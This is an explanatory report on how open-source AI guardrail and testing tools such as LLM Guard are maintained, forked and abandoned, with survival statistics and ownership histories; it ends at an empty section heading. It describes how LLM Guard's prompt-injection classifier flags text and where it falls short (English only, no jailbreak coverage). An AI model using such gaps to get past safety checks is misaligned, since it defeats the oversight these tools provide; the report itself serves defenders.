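# Forks, rebrands and abandonment in open-source AI safety tooling

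## What AI safety tools consist of and what keeps them working

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in text and produce text. Developers who build applications on them often add separate software to check that text, and much of this software is open source, meaning anyone may read the code, run it for free, change it and share the result. The tools fall into two kinds. A guardrail library runs inside a live application, where it checks the model's inputs and outputs and blocks, edits or flags any problems. A testing tool sends a model hostile prompts before launch and records which succeed.

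*LLM Guard*, a guide by Cankurt updated in October 2026, compares the testing tool Garak with a guardrail library, also called LLM Guard, from the security company Protect AI. A team runs Garak once for each new model to produce a report on the model's weaknesses, while the library returns a verdict on every request. If nobody updates a testing tool, it tries only old attacks, and a team may launch a weak model because the report was clean. An outdated guardrail keeps returning verdicts on real traffic, and those verdicts don't show how old the underlying checks are.

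Guardrail libraries also differ in design. LLM Guard is a set of scanners that each perform one check, and its last release has 15 for input and 20 for output. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails uses "rails". An input rail can reject a request or alter it, for instance by masking personal data, and an output rail can do the same to a reply. Other rails steer the conversation, or check retrieved documents and calls to outside tools. LLM Guard is easier to follow step by step. Its first release was in August 2023 and its last was in May 2025, fourteen months before Protect AI archived it.

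### One request through LLM Guard

Suppose a customer of an online shop types, "My name is John Doe and my card number is 4111111111111111. Write to the shop and ask for my refund." The application passes this text to LLM Guard before any of it reaches the model. LLM Guard runs the input scanners in the order the developer configured, according to Protect AI's *API* documentation.

The first scanner in *openai_api.py*, the project's end-to-end example, is Anonymize. According to Protect AI's *Anonymize Scanner*, it combines Presidio, a free detection library from Microsoft, with extra text patterns and models that recognise names. The card number and the name require different methods. For cards, Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists a pattern match and a checksum. The pattern catches digits of the right length and shape. The checksum, which card issuers build into the number,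 would reject nine in ten random sixteen-digit numbers. It doubles every second digit, counting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. A number passes if the total divides by 10, as it does for 4111111111111111, where the total is 30.

There is no such formula for names, so the scanner finds "John Doe" with a small language model that identifies names from context. The model will miss some names and flag some text that isn't a name. Anonymize replaces the name with the placeholder [REDACTED_PERSON_1], replaces the card number in a similar way, and stores the originals in the Vault, a lookup table that stays inside the application.

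Another scanner scores the text for prompt injection, which is the insertion of instructions meant to override the developer's. The attacker may type them directly or hide them in a web page or email that the model will read. The scanner loads a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner* lists the categories as 0 for no injection and 1 for injection, and its sample code sets the threshold for flagging text at 0.5. John Doe's refund request should score well below that.

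LLM Guard now returns the cleaned text to the application, along with a pass or fail and a risk score for each scanner. The application's own code has to read these results and act on them, because LLM Guard does not stop the request itself. This is easy to get wrong. The test in *openai_api.py* stops the request only if the text fails every scanner, while Cankurt's version of the same example stops it if the text fails any of them.

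If the request goes ahead, the model receives it from [REDACTED_PERSON_1] and drafts a letter in that name. The company that runs the model gets neither the real name nor the card number. On the way back, the Deanonymize scanner finds the placeholder in the reply, looks it up in the Vault and restores "John Doe" (Protect AI, *Deanonymize Scanner*). Another scanner, Sensitive, checks the reply for personal data with the same methods as Anonymize and can redact what it finds (Protect AI, *Sensitive Scanner*). Both published examples list Deanonymize before Sensitive, so Sensitive examines a letter that already contains the real name and cannot distinguish a name the customer supplied from one the model leaked. A developer who cares about leaks therefore has to list Sensitive first.

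### The parts that need upkeep

LLM Guard's own code is stored in a repository on the hosting site GitHub. A repository is a folder of files together with the history of every change to them, and each recorded change is called a commit. A maintainer is a person or organisation with the right to change the code and publish it. From time to time, a maintainer bundles the latest commits into a numbered release and uploads it to a package registry, a service from which other developers install software by name. The main registry for the programming language Python is PyPI.

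Even simple scanners need this attention. Protect AI's *Changelog* records that the last release, 0.3.16, fixed two scanners that redacted only the first occurrence of a match, so a forbidden word that appeared twice in a text got through once. An earlier release corrected wrong results when an application used Deanonymize several times. People who install from the registry get a fix only after a release includes it and they upgrade, and many are slow to upgrade. On pepy.tech's *llm-guard* page, versions older than 0.3.16 made up about 39% of the quarter's downloads around June 2026, a year after 0.3.16 came out. These counts include automated builds, so they don't show the exact share of users.

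Much of the work in the refund example happened in other people's code. A dependency is a package that another package needs to run, and LLM Guard both has dependencies and is one for the shop's application. Protect AI's *pyproject.toml*, the file that declares LLM Guard's dependencies, listed twelve in a version from about mid-2024. Most lines allowed a range of versions, but three named an exact version, including the one for transformers, the library that loads the classifiers. Such a pin prevents a surprise upgrade from breaking the scanners, but it also delays fixes. If the makers of transformers fix a security flaw in a later version, LLM Guard's users cannot cleanly adopt it until someone edits that line, checks that the scanners still run and publishes a release. Entries about upgrading all the libraries recur throughout LLM Guard's changelog, up to the last release.

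Developers often learn of such flaws from advisories, which are published notices of vulnerabilities that name the affected package and versions. OSV, a public database, gathers advisories from more than 20 software ecosystems and records where each flaw was introduced and where it was fixed (Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues, 2026, *Did You Forkget It?*). Programs such as GitHub's Dependabot check a project's dependencies against a database like this and send alerts, which a person must still act on. LLM Guard's developers added Dependabot three days after their first release.

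Patterns and classifier weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) determine what the scanners recognise, and both can go out of date while the code still runs perfectly. The changelog shows that the developers added patterns for Bitcoin addresses and post office boxes, restored a missing one for GitHub access tokens, and removed one for web addresses because it raised too many false alarms.

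The classifiers needed more upkeep. Between September 2023 and April 2024 the developers switched the injection scanner to a different model four times, and the changelog shows no later switch. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes the last of these models. On 20,000 prompts from datasets outside its training, it caught 99.74% of the injections, and 91.59% of the texts it flagged were injections, so about one alarm in twelve was false. This was a small gain over its predecessor, which scored 99.6% and 90.9%. These are the developer's own figures from 2024. According to the card, the classifier is limited to English and does not cover jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules.

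Protect AI says daily messages from users showed where the earlier model fell short. Keeping a classifier current therefore depends partly on users having a place to report its mistakes and on someone reading the reports. Keeping it fast also takes work, because each new classifier has to be converted to a faster format. Protect AI hosts copies of several models, some of them made by others, in one such format, ONNX, which cut the average injection check from 213 milliseconds to 104 on one ordinary Amazon server.

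LLM Guard downloads its model weights separately from its code, from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Since version 0.3.12, each release has specified the exact revision to load. This protects users from having the weights replaced without their knowledge, but it also means that by default they don't get better weights, even ones published under the same name, until a new release specifies them.

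LLM Guard also depends on its publishing accounts, one on GitHub for the code, one on PyPI for the packages, and Protect AI's company account on Hugging Face for the weights. Controlling one account doesn't give control of the others, and a company can close or neglect each one separately. Protect AI's *LLM Guard* page on PyPI shows that someone uploaded version 0.3.16 with a command-line program rather than through Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts a file directly from an automated process tied to a named repository. Whoever controls the PyPI account could therefore publish another version regardless of the repository's state, and the usual install command would fetch it. Accounts also change hands. Laiyer, the company that started LLM Guard, had become part of Protect AI by February 2024.

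### Forks, and what counts as abandoned

An open-source licence lets other people continue a project without its owner. They can make a fork, a copy of the repository that they can change independently. Developers call the original project "upstream" and the forks and programs that take code from it "downstream". Usually, a contributor forks a project to make a change and offer it back. Lefeuvre and colleagues call these copies social forks and distinguish them from hard forks, which people develop as separate software. The distinction is less clear when a social fork gains its own users.

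The same researchers counted more than 40% of GitHub repositories as forks, so a large number of forks is weak evidence that anyone is maintaining an alternative. LLM Guard has 468 forks. At least one, LLM Guard Rails, is a successor fork, which is a hard fork offered as a replacement for an original whose maintenance has slowed or stopped. Its publisher describes it as an actively maintained continuation and distributes it on PyPI as llm-guardrails-maintained, while installing llm-guard still provides Protect AI's version.

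An application that depends on a package gets a security fix by upgrading, but a fork has its own copy of the faulty code, so somebody has to apply the fix to that copy. Until they do, the fork has a one-day vulnerability, a publicly known flaw that developers have fixed in the original package but not in the fork.

It is hard to tell whether an original project has really stopped. Researchers often count a project as inactive if it has had no commits for a set period, such as 180 days. A program can apply this rule to thousands of repositories, but a project it marks inactive may still work, and its maintainers may come back. If the same limit were applied to releases, LLM Guard would have counted as inactive in February 2025, three months before its developers published another version.

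The owner of a repository archives it by deliberately setting it to read-only on the hosting site. Ben's guide *LLM Guard Is Archived*, published by a vendor that sells a replacement, explains that nobody can then add commits, merge proposed changes or handle bug reports, but the licence still applies and the package still installs.

A project is abandoned when nobody maintains it any longer, as shown by archiving or a statement from its maintainers. LLM Guard has been archived, and Protect AI has said it no longer maintains the code or the Hugging Face models. This definition excludes inactive projects whose maintainers stopped responding without archiving them or announcing an end to maintenance, so it will tend to undercount abandoned projects.

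### Who fixes a flaw, who tells users, and how users can know

If someone found a new flaw in LLM Guard today, similar to the one that left repeated words unredacted, Protect AI could reopen the repository and fix it, or the publisher of a fork could repair the fork. A company that uses the library could also patch its own installation without telling anyone.

A security advisory for llm-guard would name that package, so people who had installed a fork under another name might never see it. Lefeuvre and colleagues point out that vulnerability databases track only the major, well-known forks. It is also unclear whether anyone would write an advisory for a classifier that misses a new kind of attack, since the code may contain no mistake.

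Users may not know that a tool has stopped being maintained if nobody tells them. The description on LLM Guard's PyPI page includes the line "we're constantly improving and updating the repository". It dates from the May 2025 upload, and only a new release can replace it.

Few researchers have studied these questions for guardrail libraries. Most available measurements cover open-source packages in general, few of which have classifier weights to maintain, so the results are more likely to hold for a guardrail's code and dependencies than for its ability to recognise an attack.

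## How many AI safety tools are still maintained

The closest thing to a census of AI safety tools covers testing tools, not guardrail libraries. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 open-source tools for measuring robustness. Robustness is how well a machine-learning model performs when its input changes, for example when someone alters a few pixels of a photograph to make the model mislabel it. On 21 January 2026, five of the tools were active, 22 were inactive, and Microsoft had archived the remaining one, PromptBench.

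The numbers come from repository mining, which measures projects from their public record of commits, issues, releases and forks. This kind of research takes few resources and anyone can repeat it, but the results depend on which projects the researchers collect and what they count as evidence that a project is maintained.

### From 334 candidates to 28 tools

The researchers began with 11 tools from an earlier comparison. They took 43 search terms from those tools' descriptions, package names and import statements (the lines of code that load a package). Some terms were general, such as "model robustness", and others were technical, such as "import art", which loads the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). They searched GitHub's repositories for each term and kept up to ten Python projects with the most stars, which are GitHub's version of likes. They also searched the code on GitHub for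 each term and kept up to the first ten results. After they removed duplicates and the original 11 tools, 334 candidates remained.

The lead author then checked every candidate by hand, and a second author reviewed the doubtful ones. They kept a repository if it was public, had an approved open-source licence, documented what it did, had robustness testing as a stated purpose, and offered reusable software rather than the scripts behind a single paper. Seventeen candidates passed, which brought the total from the original 11 to 28.

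The search terms came from established tools, so they can miss newer software described in different terms. Only three of the 28 tools target large language models, and Garak isn't among them. The count also excludes forks, so if a fork has replaced an inactive original, only the original is counted.

The last step was to classify each tool's repository as archived, active or inactive. An unarchived repository counted as active if its default branch, the main line of its code, had received a commit in the previous 180 days (since 25 July 2025), and as inactive otherwise. The five active tools were ART, SecML-Malware, SecML-Torch, ASTRA-RL and LLMart.

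The number of tools counted as active depends heavily on the 180-day limit. Eleven of the 28 tools had a commit in 2025, so as many as eleven (39%) would have counted as active under a one-year limit, instead of five (18%). Seven tools had their last commit in 2022 or earlier and would count as inactive under any reasonable limit.

Popularity is a poor guide to which tools are active. CleverHans, a library of attacks for testing models, had the most stars (6,402), forks and watchers (people following a repository's updates) of any tool in the study, but its last commit was in 2023. ART, a foundation-hosted tool, had 5,784 stars and recent commits. CleverHans still gained 221 stars in 2025, more than the 171 gained by SecML-Malware, SecML-Torch, ASTRA-RL and LLMart combined. Stars accumulate over a project's whole life, so people who treat a star count as a sign of trust are mostly relying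 on past attention.

### How long a tool stays active

Counting the tools maintained on a given date doesn't show how long tools last. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live, can estimate this because it includes the tools that are still maintained. Averaging the lifetimes of only the tools that have stopped gives too low an answer.

A project that is still active on the day of data collection is "censored". The researchers know that it has lasted at least until then, but not when it will stop. The Kaplan-Meier estimator makes use of this partial information. It gives S(t), the estimated probability that a project is still active at age t:

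$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Each t_i is an age at which at least one project became inactive, and d_i is the number of projects that became inactive at that age. The number still under observation just before that age is n_i, which excludes projects that have already become inactive and those whose records end at a younger age (censored projects). The share of these n_i projects that stayed active past age t_i is 1 − d_i/n_i, and multiplying these shares together gives the chance of staying active past all of those ages.

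Of five hypothetical projects, A became inactive at age one, C at three and D at four. B is still active at age two, and E at age six.

| Age in years | Event | n_i | d_i | 1 − d_i/n_i | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A becomes inactive | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| 2 | B's record ends, still active | | | | 0.80 |
| 3 | C becomes inactive | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.53 |
| 4 | D becomes inactive | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.27 |
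| 6 | E's record ends, still active | | | | 0.27 |

B never lowers the estimate, but fewer projects remain after its record ends, so each later loss lowers the estimate more. The median is the age at which S(t) first falls to 0.5 or below, which here is four years. Without B and E, the median would be three years. After year four, the estimate stays at 0.27 and is based on a single project.

Owotogbe and colleagues applied this method to the 27 tools that weren't archived. Of these, 22 had become inactive and five were still active, so their records were censored. A tool counted as inactive from 180 days after its last commit. The median time to inactivity was 40.63 months, or about 3.4 years. The estimated probability of still being active was 92.44% after one year and 30.42% after five. The one-year figure equals 26/27 × 24/25, which is consistent with one tool becoming inactive, the record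 of a still-active tool ending, and then a second tool becoming inactive, all within the first year.

The paper also gives a lower set of estimates, with a median of 34.7 months and survival of 85.7% at one year and 25.5% at five. The two medians differ by almost exactly 180 days, so the lower figures probably count a tool as inactive from its last commit. If so, the typical tool gets its last commit when it is just under three years old and counts as inactive under the 180-day rule about six months later.

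The estimates mean little beyond about five years because so few tools remain under observation. The method also ignores pauses, so a tool that went quiet for a year and then came back counts as active throughout. Any of the 22 inactive tools could still come back.

The choice of sample matters here too. Coelho, Valente and colleagues (2020), in *Is this GitHub Project Maintained?*, drew the same kind of curve for 2,856 popular GitHub projects and found that half had stopped after about 50 months. But they included only projects with at least two years of history that their own model had labelled unmaintained, which excluded early failures and projects that were still going.

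### What the active tools have in common

Owotogbe and colleagues also compared the five active tools with the 22 inactive ones on 12 features measured over the previous 24 months, including commits, contributors, issues (bug reports and requests from users) and pull requests (proposed changes to the code). For each feature, they used the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the projects and checks whether one group ranks higher than chance would explain. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups were alike.

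Nine of the 12 features had p-values of 0.05 or less, the usual standard. But with 12 independent tests at that standard, there is a 46% chance of at least one false alarm if nothing differs. The Holm correction guards against this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11 and so on, until a result exceeds 0.05. Six features passed this stricter test. Active tools had more contributors and more commits, both overall and from their busiest developer. Their maintainers had closed more issues, and had merged and closed more pull requests.

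Active tools had a median of seven contributors and 144 commits over the two years, while both medians were zero for inactive tools. The number of forks didn't differ significantly.

Active tools were bound to have more commits, and therefore more contributors, because a tool counted as active if it had recent commits. Closed issues are more informative, because a maintainer can answer a bug report without changing any code. The median number of closed issues was 16 for active tools and zero for inactive ones.

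Five projects can support only weak conclusions. The median of five values is the middle one, so adding or removing a single project can change it a lot. ART is also so much bigger than the other four that it dominates any average. Inactive tools weren't consistently slower to respond to users. CleverHans took an average of 80 days to close an issue, while ART took 173. The comparison also can't show whether having more contributors keeps a tool active or being active attracts more contributors.

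### Other counts and other definitions

The robustness study took much of its design from research on fairness tools, which are meant to find and reduce bias in a model's decisions. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025) classified 32.2% of these tools as active, 62.7% as inactive and 5.1% as archived. The paper gives the number of tools as 61 in the text and 50 in the abstract, but the percentages fit 59.

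The study defined an active tool as one with a commit in the past six months. An inactive tool was typically one that its maintainers had declared unmaintained and that had seen little activity for two years. The study assigned these labels using a classifier trained on 1,003 other repositories whose status was already known, rather than by applying the definitions directly.

Their comparison of features covers 20 active and 36 inactive tools, more than the one for robustness tools. They didn't correct for multiple tests. Six features pass a Holm correction of their published p-values, and five of these also passed for robustness tools: contributors, commits, closed issues, closed pull requests and merged pull requests. This confirmation is partly circular, because the classifier had used many of the same features to decide which tools were active.

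A companion study, *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025), set the limit at one year and again found 32% active, this time out of 62 tools. That is higher than the 18% found for robustness tools, but the order could reverse if a one-year limit were used for both, because up to 39% of the robustness tools would then count as active.

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the code runs, rather than relying on activity labels. It covered 31 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and scoring code) that measure prompt injection, jailbreaks, or hallucination, in which a model makes things up, in large language models. Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run each one on a powerful server. They allowed four hours for setup and debugging, and the study kept the better result.

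Of the 31 benchmarks, 21 (68%) ran, but only 12 (39%) ran without changes to the code. The testers couldn't get three others to run, and the remaining seven had no public code. The most common problems were mismatched package versions and file paths that didn't exist on the testers' machine.

One cause was version 1.0 of OpenAI's Python library, which replaced the old commands for calling a model. Of the 21 benchmarks whose code uses the library, six had problems as a result. Four used the old commands without stating which version they needed, and two mixed old and new commands, so no single version would work. One of the two testers repaired the code by rewriting the calls, while the other added a compatibility layer or altered the library itself. Two teams that report results on the same benchmark may therefore have run different code.

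Only half of the benchmarks with code ran as published, even though the benchmarks had more commits than a comparison group of 168 code repositories from the same research areas, and their latest commits were about as recent. Benchmarks with a prominent author had more citations, as did those with working code, but Chu and colleagues found no significant link between citations and how often anyone maintained the repository.

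*Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (Hasan, Yasmin and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study that gives a baseline for ordinary software. It covers 403,048 libraries on Maven, a package registry for Java, excluding those with only one release and those less than a year old. The study counted a library as abandoned if it had published no release in the last two years, and 206,768 libraries (51%) were abandoned by that definition. Among libraries created between 2015 and 2021, about a quarter published their last release within a year of creation, and between 39.7% and 48.1% did so within two years, depending on when they were created.

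Between 62% and 67% of the Maven libraries created from 2015 to 2019 had published their last release within four years of being created. In the lower set of estimates for robustness tools, which probably counts from the last commit, 70% had stopped by that age. Because there were only 27 robustness tools, these figures are too close to show that AI testing tools stop sooner than other software.

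Counting releases suits people who install from a registry, but two years is a long time to wait before calling a tool inactive. Under the Maven rule, LLM Guard would count as active until May 2027, two years after its last release and ten months after Protect AI archived it.

### Does inactive mean abandoned?

Owotogbe and colleagues say that inactivity doesn't mean a tool has been abandoned, because an inactive tool may be stable and usable. Hasan and colleagues treat two years without a release as abandonment, though they accept that some mature libraries may need no more releases.

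Coelho and colleagues trained a model to recognise unmaintained projects from features such as commits, issues and pull requests, then surveyed the developers of projects it flagged. Together with 21 projects whose documentation already declared them unmaintained, this gave them information on 133 projects. Of these, 41 (31%) were deprecated, meaning that the developers planned no more work on them, even to fix bugs. The developers of another 54 (41%) considered their projects finished and had no more features to add, but would still fix an important bug.

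The researchers counted finished projects as unmaintained, which made 80% of the model's flags correct. Counting them as maintained lowers the figure to 38%. This also matters for the fairness tools, because Mim and colleagues trained their classifier on data from the same research.

Coelho and Valente's earlier survey, *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017), found a smaller share of finished projects. Of 118 developers whose projects had gone a year without commits, 17 said the work was complete. One wrote that the software "works great and needs no updates for any reason", because it relied only on git and standard Unix utilities, which are extremely stable.

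Few AI testing tools have that advantage. They depend on machine-learning frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which keep changing, and researchers keep publishing new attacks. In the 28 robustness repositories, 320 issues and pull requests mentioned an API, the interface through which one program calls another, and 104 mentioned deprecation. Tools that nobody updates can stop working, as the benchmarks did when OpenAI changed its library. Calling CleverHans "finished" is therefore a weaker defence than saying the same of a git utility.

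*Beyond the Grave* (Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) examined 18,247 scientific software projects and found 2,984 that had looked abandoned under a six-month rule but later received new commits. The number of projects counted as abandoned also depended on the inactivity limit, falling from 18,030 with a one-month limit to 8,010 with a 36-month limit.

Students examined the history of 750 of these revived projects, chosen from the better-known ones. They found that 27.9% had made a lasting recovery, while 31.6% had recovered and then declined again. Another 11.5% had not really revived, because either bots had made all the new commits or the project had fallen silent again after five or fewer. Projects with a lasting recovery had typically paused for three months, compared with six months for those that declined again. A silence of 180 days is therefore a bad sign, but it doesn't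 prove that a project has been abandoned.

Between 11% and 13% of the libraries in Hasan and colleagues' study that ever went two years without a release later published another one, so the study's two-year limit would wrongly count them as abandoned. About 26,600 libraries came back after a gap that long, and 206,768 were silent when the study ended. Hasan and colleagues defend the limit on the ground that only 6.6% of their libraries ever had such a gap between releases, but 6.6% is a share of all libraries, including those that never paused. Two years of silence is still much stronger evidence of abandonment than six months.

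*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) defines a project as abandoned when it loses its core developers. This had happened to 315 of the 1,932 popular GitHub projects studied (16%). New core developers took over 128 of the 315 (41%), and those projects survived. A rule based on commit dates won't detect this turnover if the new developers arrive within a few months.

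A commit rule can also misclassify a neglected project as active. One commit in 180 days is enough, even if it only corrects a spelling mistake or comes from an automated program such as Dependabot. Of the 103 projects whose developers confirmed that they were unmaintained or finished, 77 had received a commit within the past year, so a one-year rule would have counted them as active.

*MALTA* (2026) proposes a score that is harder to satisfy. It ignores trivial commits, such as those that only edit documentation or merge branches, and compares the recent rate of the remaining commits with the project's earlier rate:

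$$S_{dev} = \min\left(1, \frac{\lambda_e}{\lambda_b}\right) \cdot e^{-t/180}$$

Here λ_b is the rate of substantive commits in an earlier period, λ_e is the rate in a recent period, and t is the number of days since the last substantive commit. Suppose a project had 20 such commits in one year and four in the next, the last of them 90 days ago. Its score is 0.2 × 0.61, or 0.12 out of a possible 1, although the 180-day rule classifies it as active. The score detects decline well, but it can't identify a finished project, which scores zero if it has no recent commits.

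A better formula may not be enough to tell whether a tool is still maintained. *Individual context-free online community health indicators fail to identify open source software* (2023) argues that interpreting such indicators requires in-depth knowledge of the project, and notes that some maintainers leave without announcing it.

Maintenance is especially hard to judge for guardrail libraries, because the code can change while the classifiers stay the same. LLM Guard's last release came about thirteen months after its developers last switched the model in its injection scanner. The commits behind that release would count as activity even if no one was still working on detecting new kinds of attack.

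The 18% figure for robustness tools also can't be used as an estimate for guardrails. Twenty of the 28 robustness tools accompany a research paper, and most come from universities. LLM Guard and NeMo Guardrails come from companies, which start and stop projects for different reasons.

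## Why guardrail projects stop being maintained

LLM Guard belonged to three companies in just under two years. No reason for its closure is publicly known, so the main evidence is the dates of its releases, sales and commits.

### LLM Guard's three owners

Laiyer AI, a start-up founded by Neal Swaelens and Oleksandr Yaremchuk, created the LLM Guard repository on 27 July 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. The first release followed eleven days later. Laiyer planned a commercial product early on, and Yaremchuk told Help Net Security that a cloud version would come out within a month. In November 2023, Laiyer added its own prompt-injection classifier because there had been "no concerted effort" in open source to release an updated model, according to the company's *Announcing LLM Guard 0.3.3 Release*.

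Protect AI (2024) announced on 31 January that it had bought Laiyer and would offer a commercial version of LLM Guard with more features. The announcement's subheading lists 2.5 million monthly downloads for the tool, but according to the text below it, that figure was for Laiyer's models on Hugging Face. The library itself had about 13,000 downloads in 30 days.

On 28 April, Palo Alto Networks (2025), a large security company, announced an agreement to buy Protect AI. The last LLM Guard release in Protect AI's changelog is dated three weeks later, 19 May. Palo Alto Networks completed the purchase on 22 July.

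| Period | Owner | Releases | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 to January 2024 | Laiyer AI | 18 | 9 days |
| February to August 2024 | Protect AI | 6 | 39 days |
| September 2024 to 21 July 2025 | Protect AI | 1 | |
| 22 July 2025 to July 2026 | Palo Alto Networks | 0 | |

The single release in the third period came 270 days after the one before it.

LLM Guard showed some activity after its last release. sekaigate's *LLM - Blue Team*, a list of defensive tools, dates the project's latest update to 3 September 2025. Ecosyste.ms recorded a push (an upload of commits) on 13 October, and an early 2026 copy of Protect AI's GitHub page shows an update on 15 December. The dates probably differ because the sites track different things. They don't show that a person was still fixing bugs, since a push may be automated or go to a side branch that never reaches users. The changelog lists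 no changes under its heading for version 0.3.17.

Ben, whose company sells a replacement for LLM Guard, says the project was archived on 9 July 2026. Other records are consistent with that date but don't confirm it. Protect AI's GitHub page listed LLM Guard as an ordinary public repository in February 2026 or later, and Cankurt described it as archived by 25 October. Cankurt also reports that Protect AI said maintenance had ended, but doesn't give a reason.

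### Did the purchase by Palo Alto Networks end it?

Ben presents LLM Guard's decline as typical of open-source projects backed by venture capital: a larger company buys the owner, priorities shift and development slows. Several facts support this. Palo Alto Networks published no LLM Guard release in the year after it bought Protect AI. Its announcement of the purchase describes Protect AI's technology as a cornerstone of Prisma AIRS, a paid platform that already had customers, and doesn't mention LLM Guard or open source. Prisma AIRS includes runtime protection, which LLM Guard also provides, so the company has little reason to maintain the free tool.

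But the slowdown started too early for the purchase of Protect AI to explain all of it. LLM Guard had no releases for nine months after August 2024, and the deal became public only eight months into that gap. RepositoryStats' *protectai / llm-guard*, in a copy from about February 2025, lists 492 commits, the latest three months old. The purchase could have caused this lull only if the companies were already in talks by then or Protect AI was preparing to sell.

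Protect AI's other projects also suggest that the acquisition alone doesn't explain why maintenance stopped. Three of the five main open-source tools listed on its GitHub page had stopped receiving updates before the deal. AI Exploits was last updated in October 2024, and NB Defense and Vulnhuntr were last updated on 6 February 2025. ModelScan, which checks model files for malicious code, received an update in February 2026, seven months after the purchase closed, so the new owner didn't stop work on everything it had bought.

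LLM Guard's first sale, to Protect AI, may have contributed as much to the decline in its maintenance as its second. The average gap between releases grew from 9 days to 39 after that sale. Some of that slowdown would be normal, because a new tool needs frequent corrections at first. The later gap of nine months is harder to explain this way, because the libraries the tool depended on and the attacks it was meant to detect kept changing.

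A lack of users is an unlikely cause. According to pepy.tech, people and automated builds downloaded LLM Guard 269,747 times in 30 days around mid-2026, more than a year after its last release. That is about twenty times the figure Protect AI gave when it bought Laiyer. The downloads brought in no money directly, so rising use gave the owner more people to support but no direct revenue to pay for it.

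Protect AI had probably already reduced its work on LLM Guard by late 2024, and the purchase probably made a recovery less likely. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, since LLM Guard might have been archived even without the purchase.

### Eight other projects

Other guardrail libraries and testing tools help show whether LLM Guard's history is typical. Cankurt's directory entry *Rebuff* covers a prompt-injection detector that also belonged to Protect AI. Vigil is a set of scanners that Adam Swanda wrote while working at the AI security company Robust Intelligence. LangKit measures the safety and quality of prompts and replies, and WhyLabs' GitHub page still listed it in mid-2026.

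Microsoft's *Counterfit* automates attacks on machine-learning models, and Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT to test generative AI. Guardrails AI is a guardrail library from the company of the same name. beam's *Is guardrails-ai/guardrails still actively maintained?* (2026) automatically tracks the library's activity.

| Project | Owner | Last release or recorded change | Status | Reason reported | Source |
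|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuff | Protect AI | Version 0.1.1, January 2024 | Archived 16 May 2025 | Work moved to LLM Guard | Cankurt |
| Vigil | Adam Swanda | Version 0.10.3-alpha, 31 December 2023; push on 31 January 2024 | Inactive in March 2025, not archived | None in its documentation | RepositoryStats, Ecosyste.ms |
| LangKit | WhyLabs | Push on 29 October 2024 | Unclear; not marked archived in mid-2026 | None on WhyLabs' GitHub page | Ecosyste.ms, WhyLabs |
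| Counterfit | Microsoft | Push on 4 October 2023 | Inactive in March 2025 | None on its GitHub page | Ecosyste.ms, Microsoft |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Push on 3 September 2025 | Active in September 2025 | | Ecosyste.ms |
| ModelScan | Protect AI, now part of Palo Alto Networks | Update on 18 February 2026 | Active in February 2026 | | Protect AI |
| NeMo Guardrails | NVIDIA | Update on 2 April 2026 | Active in April 2026 | | sekaigate |
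| Guardrails AI | Guardrails AI | Commit on 26 August 2026 | Active in October 2026 | | beam |

These are well-known projects rather than a random sample, so the fact that half survived doesn't give a survival rate for guardrail projects in general. The dates also come from copies made at different times. Ecosyste.ms last checked LangKit on the day of the push listed in the table, so later commits may be missing from it.

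On beam, Guardrails AI counts as "stalling", with a score of 0.6 out of 10, because its activity dropped over the previous seven days. Under the 180-day rule, it would still count as active until February 2027 even if nobody made another commit.

### Overtaken by newer tools

In general software, competition is the most common reason projects fail. In Coelho and Valente's 2017 survey of 104 popular GitHub projects that had failed, 27 had lost out to a competitor and another 20 had become obsolete. The main developer's lack of time and lack of interest each accounted for 18. Acquisition was among the rarest reasons.

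Newer tools from the same owner also overtook some of the projects in the table. Microsoft's Counterfit received its last recorded push four and a half months before the company released PyRIT. Counterfit's example targets include a classifier of film reviews, a reader of handwritten digits and a detector of credit card fraud, and most of its text attacks have dates from 2018 to 2021 in their names. These targets and attacks are a poor match for chatbots, so Microsoft had reason to start again rather than adapt the old tool. Counterfit may still be useful for the older kinds of model it was designed to test.

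After buying Laiyer, Protect AI had two tools for detecting prompt injection, Rebuff and LLM Guard. Rebuff combined fixed rules, a comparison with stored attacks, a language model that judged the text, and canary words (hidden markers that reveal a leak if they appear where they shouldn't). PyPI's *Rebuff.ai* page calls it "still a prototype", and its sample code requires a key for OpenAI's paid service. LLM Guard could run its classifier on the user's machine.

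Rebuff's last release came out in the same month that Protect AI bought Laiyer. A copy of Ecosyste.ms' *protectai / rebuff* from about August 2025 dates the last push to a year earlier, so the repository had probably been inactive for about nine months when Protect AI archived it. The archiving came 18 days after the Palo Alto Networks deal was announced and three days before LLM Guard's last release. Protect AI may have been tidying up its projects ahead of the sale, but Rebuff was an obvious candidate for archiving anyway because it was a long-inactive prototype with a successor.

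When an owner replaces its own tool, users can at least switch to the replacement. Protect AI moved from Rebuff to LLM Guard, but LLM Guard was archived less than fourteen months after Rebuff, so users who had followed the move had to migrate again.

### Acquisitions and paid products

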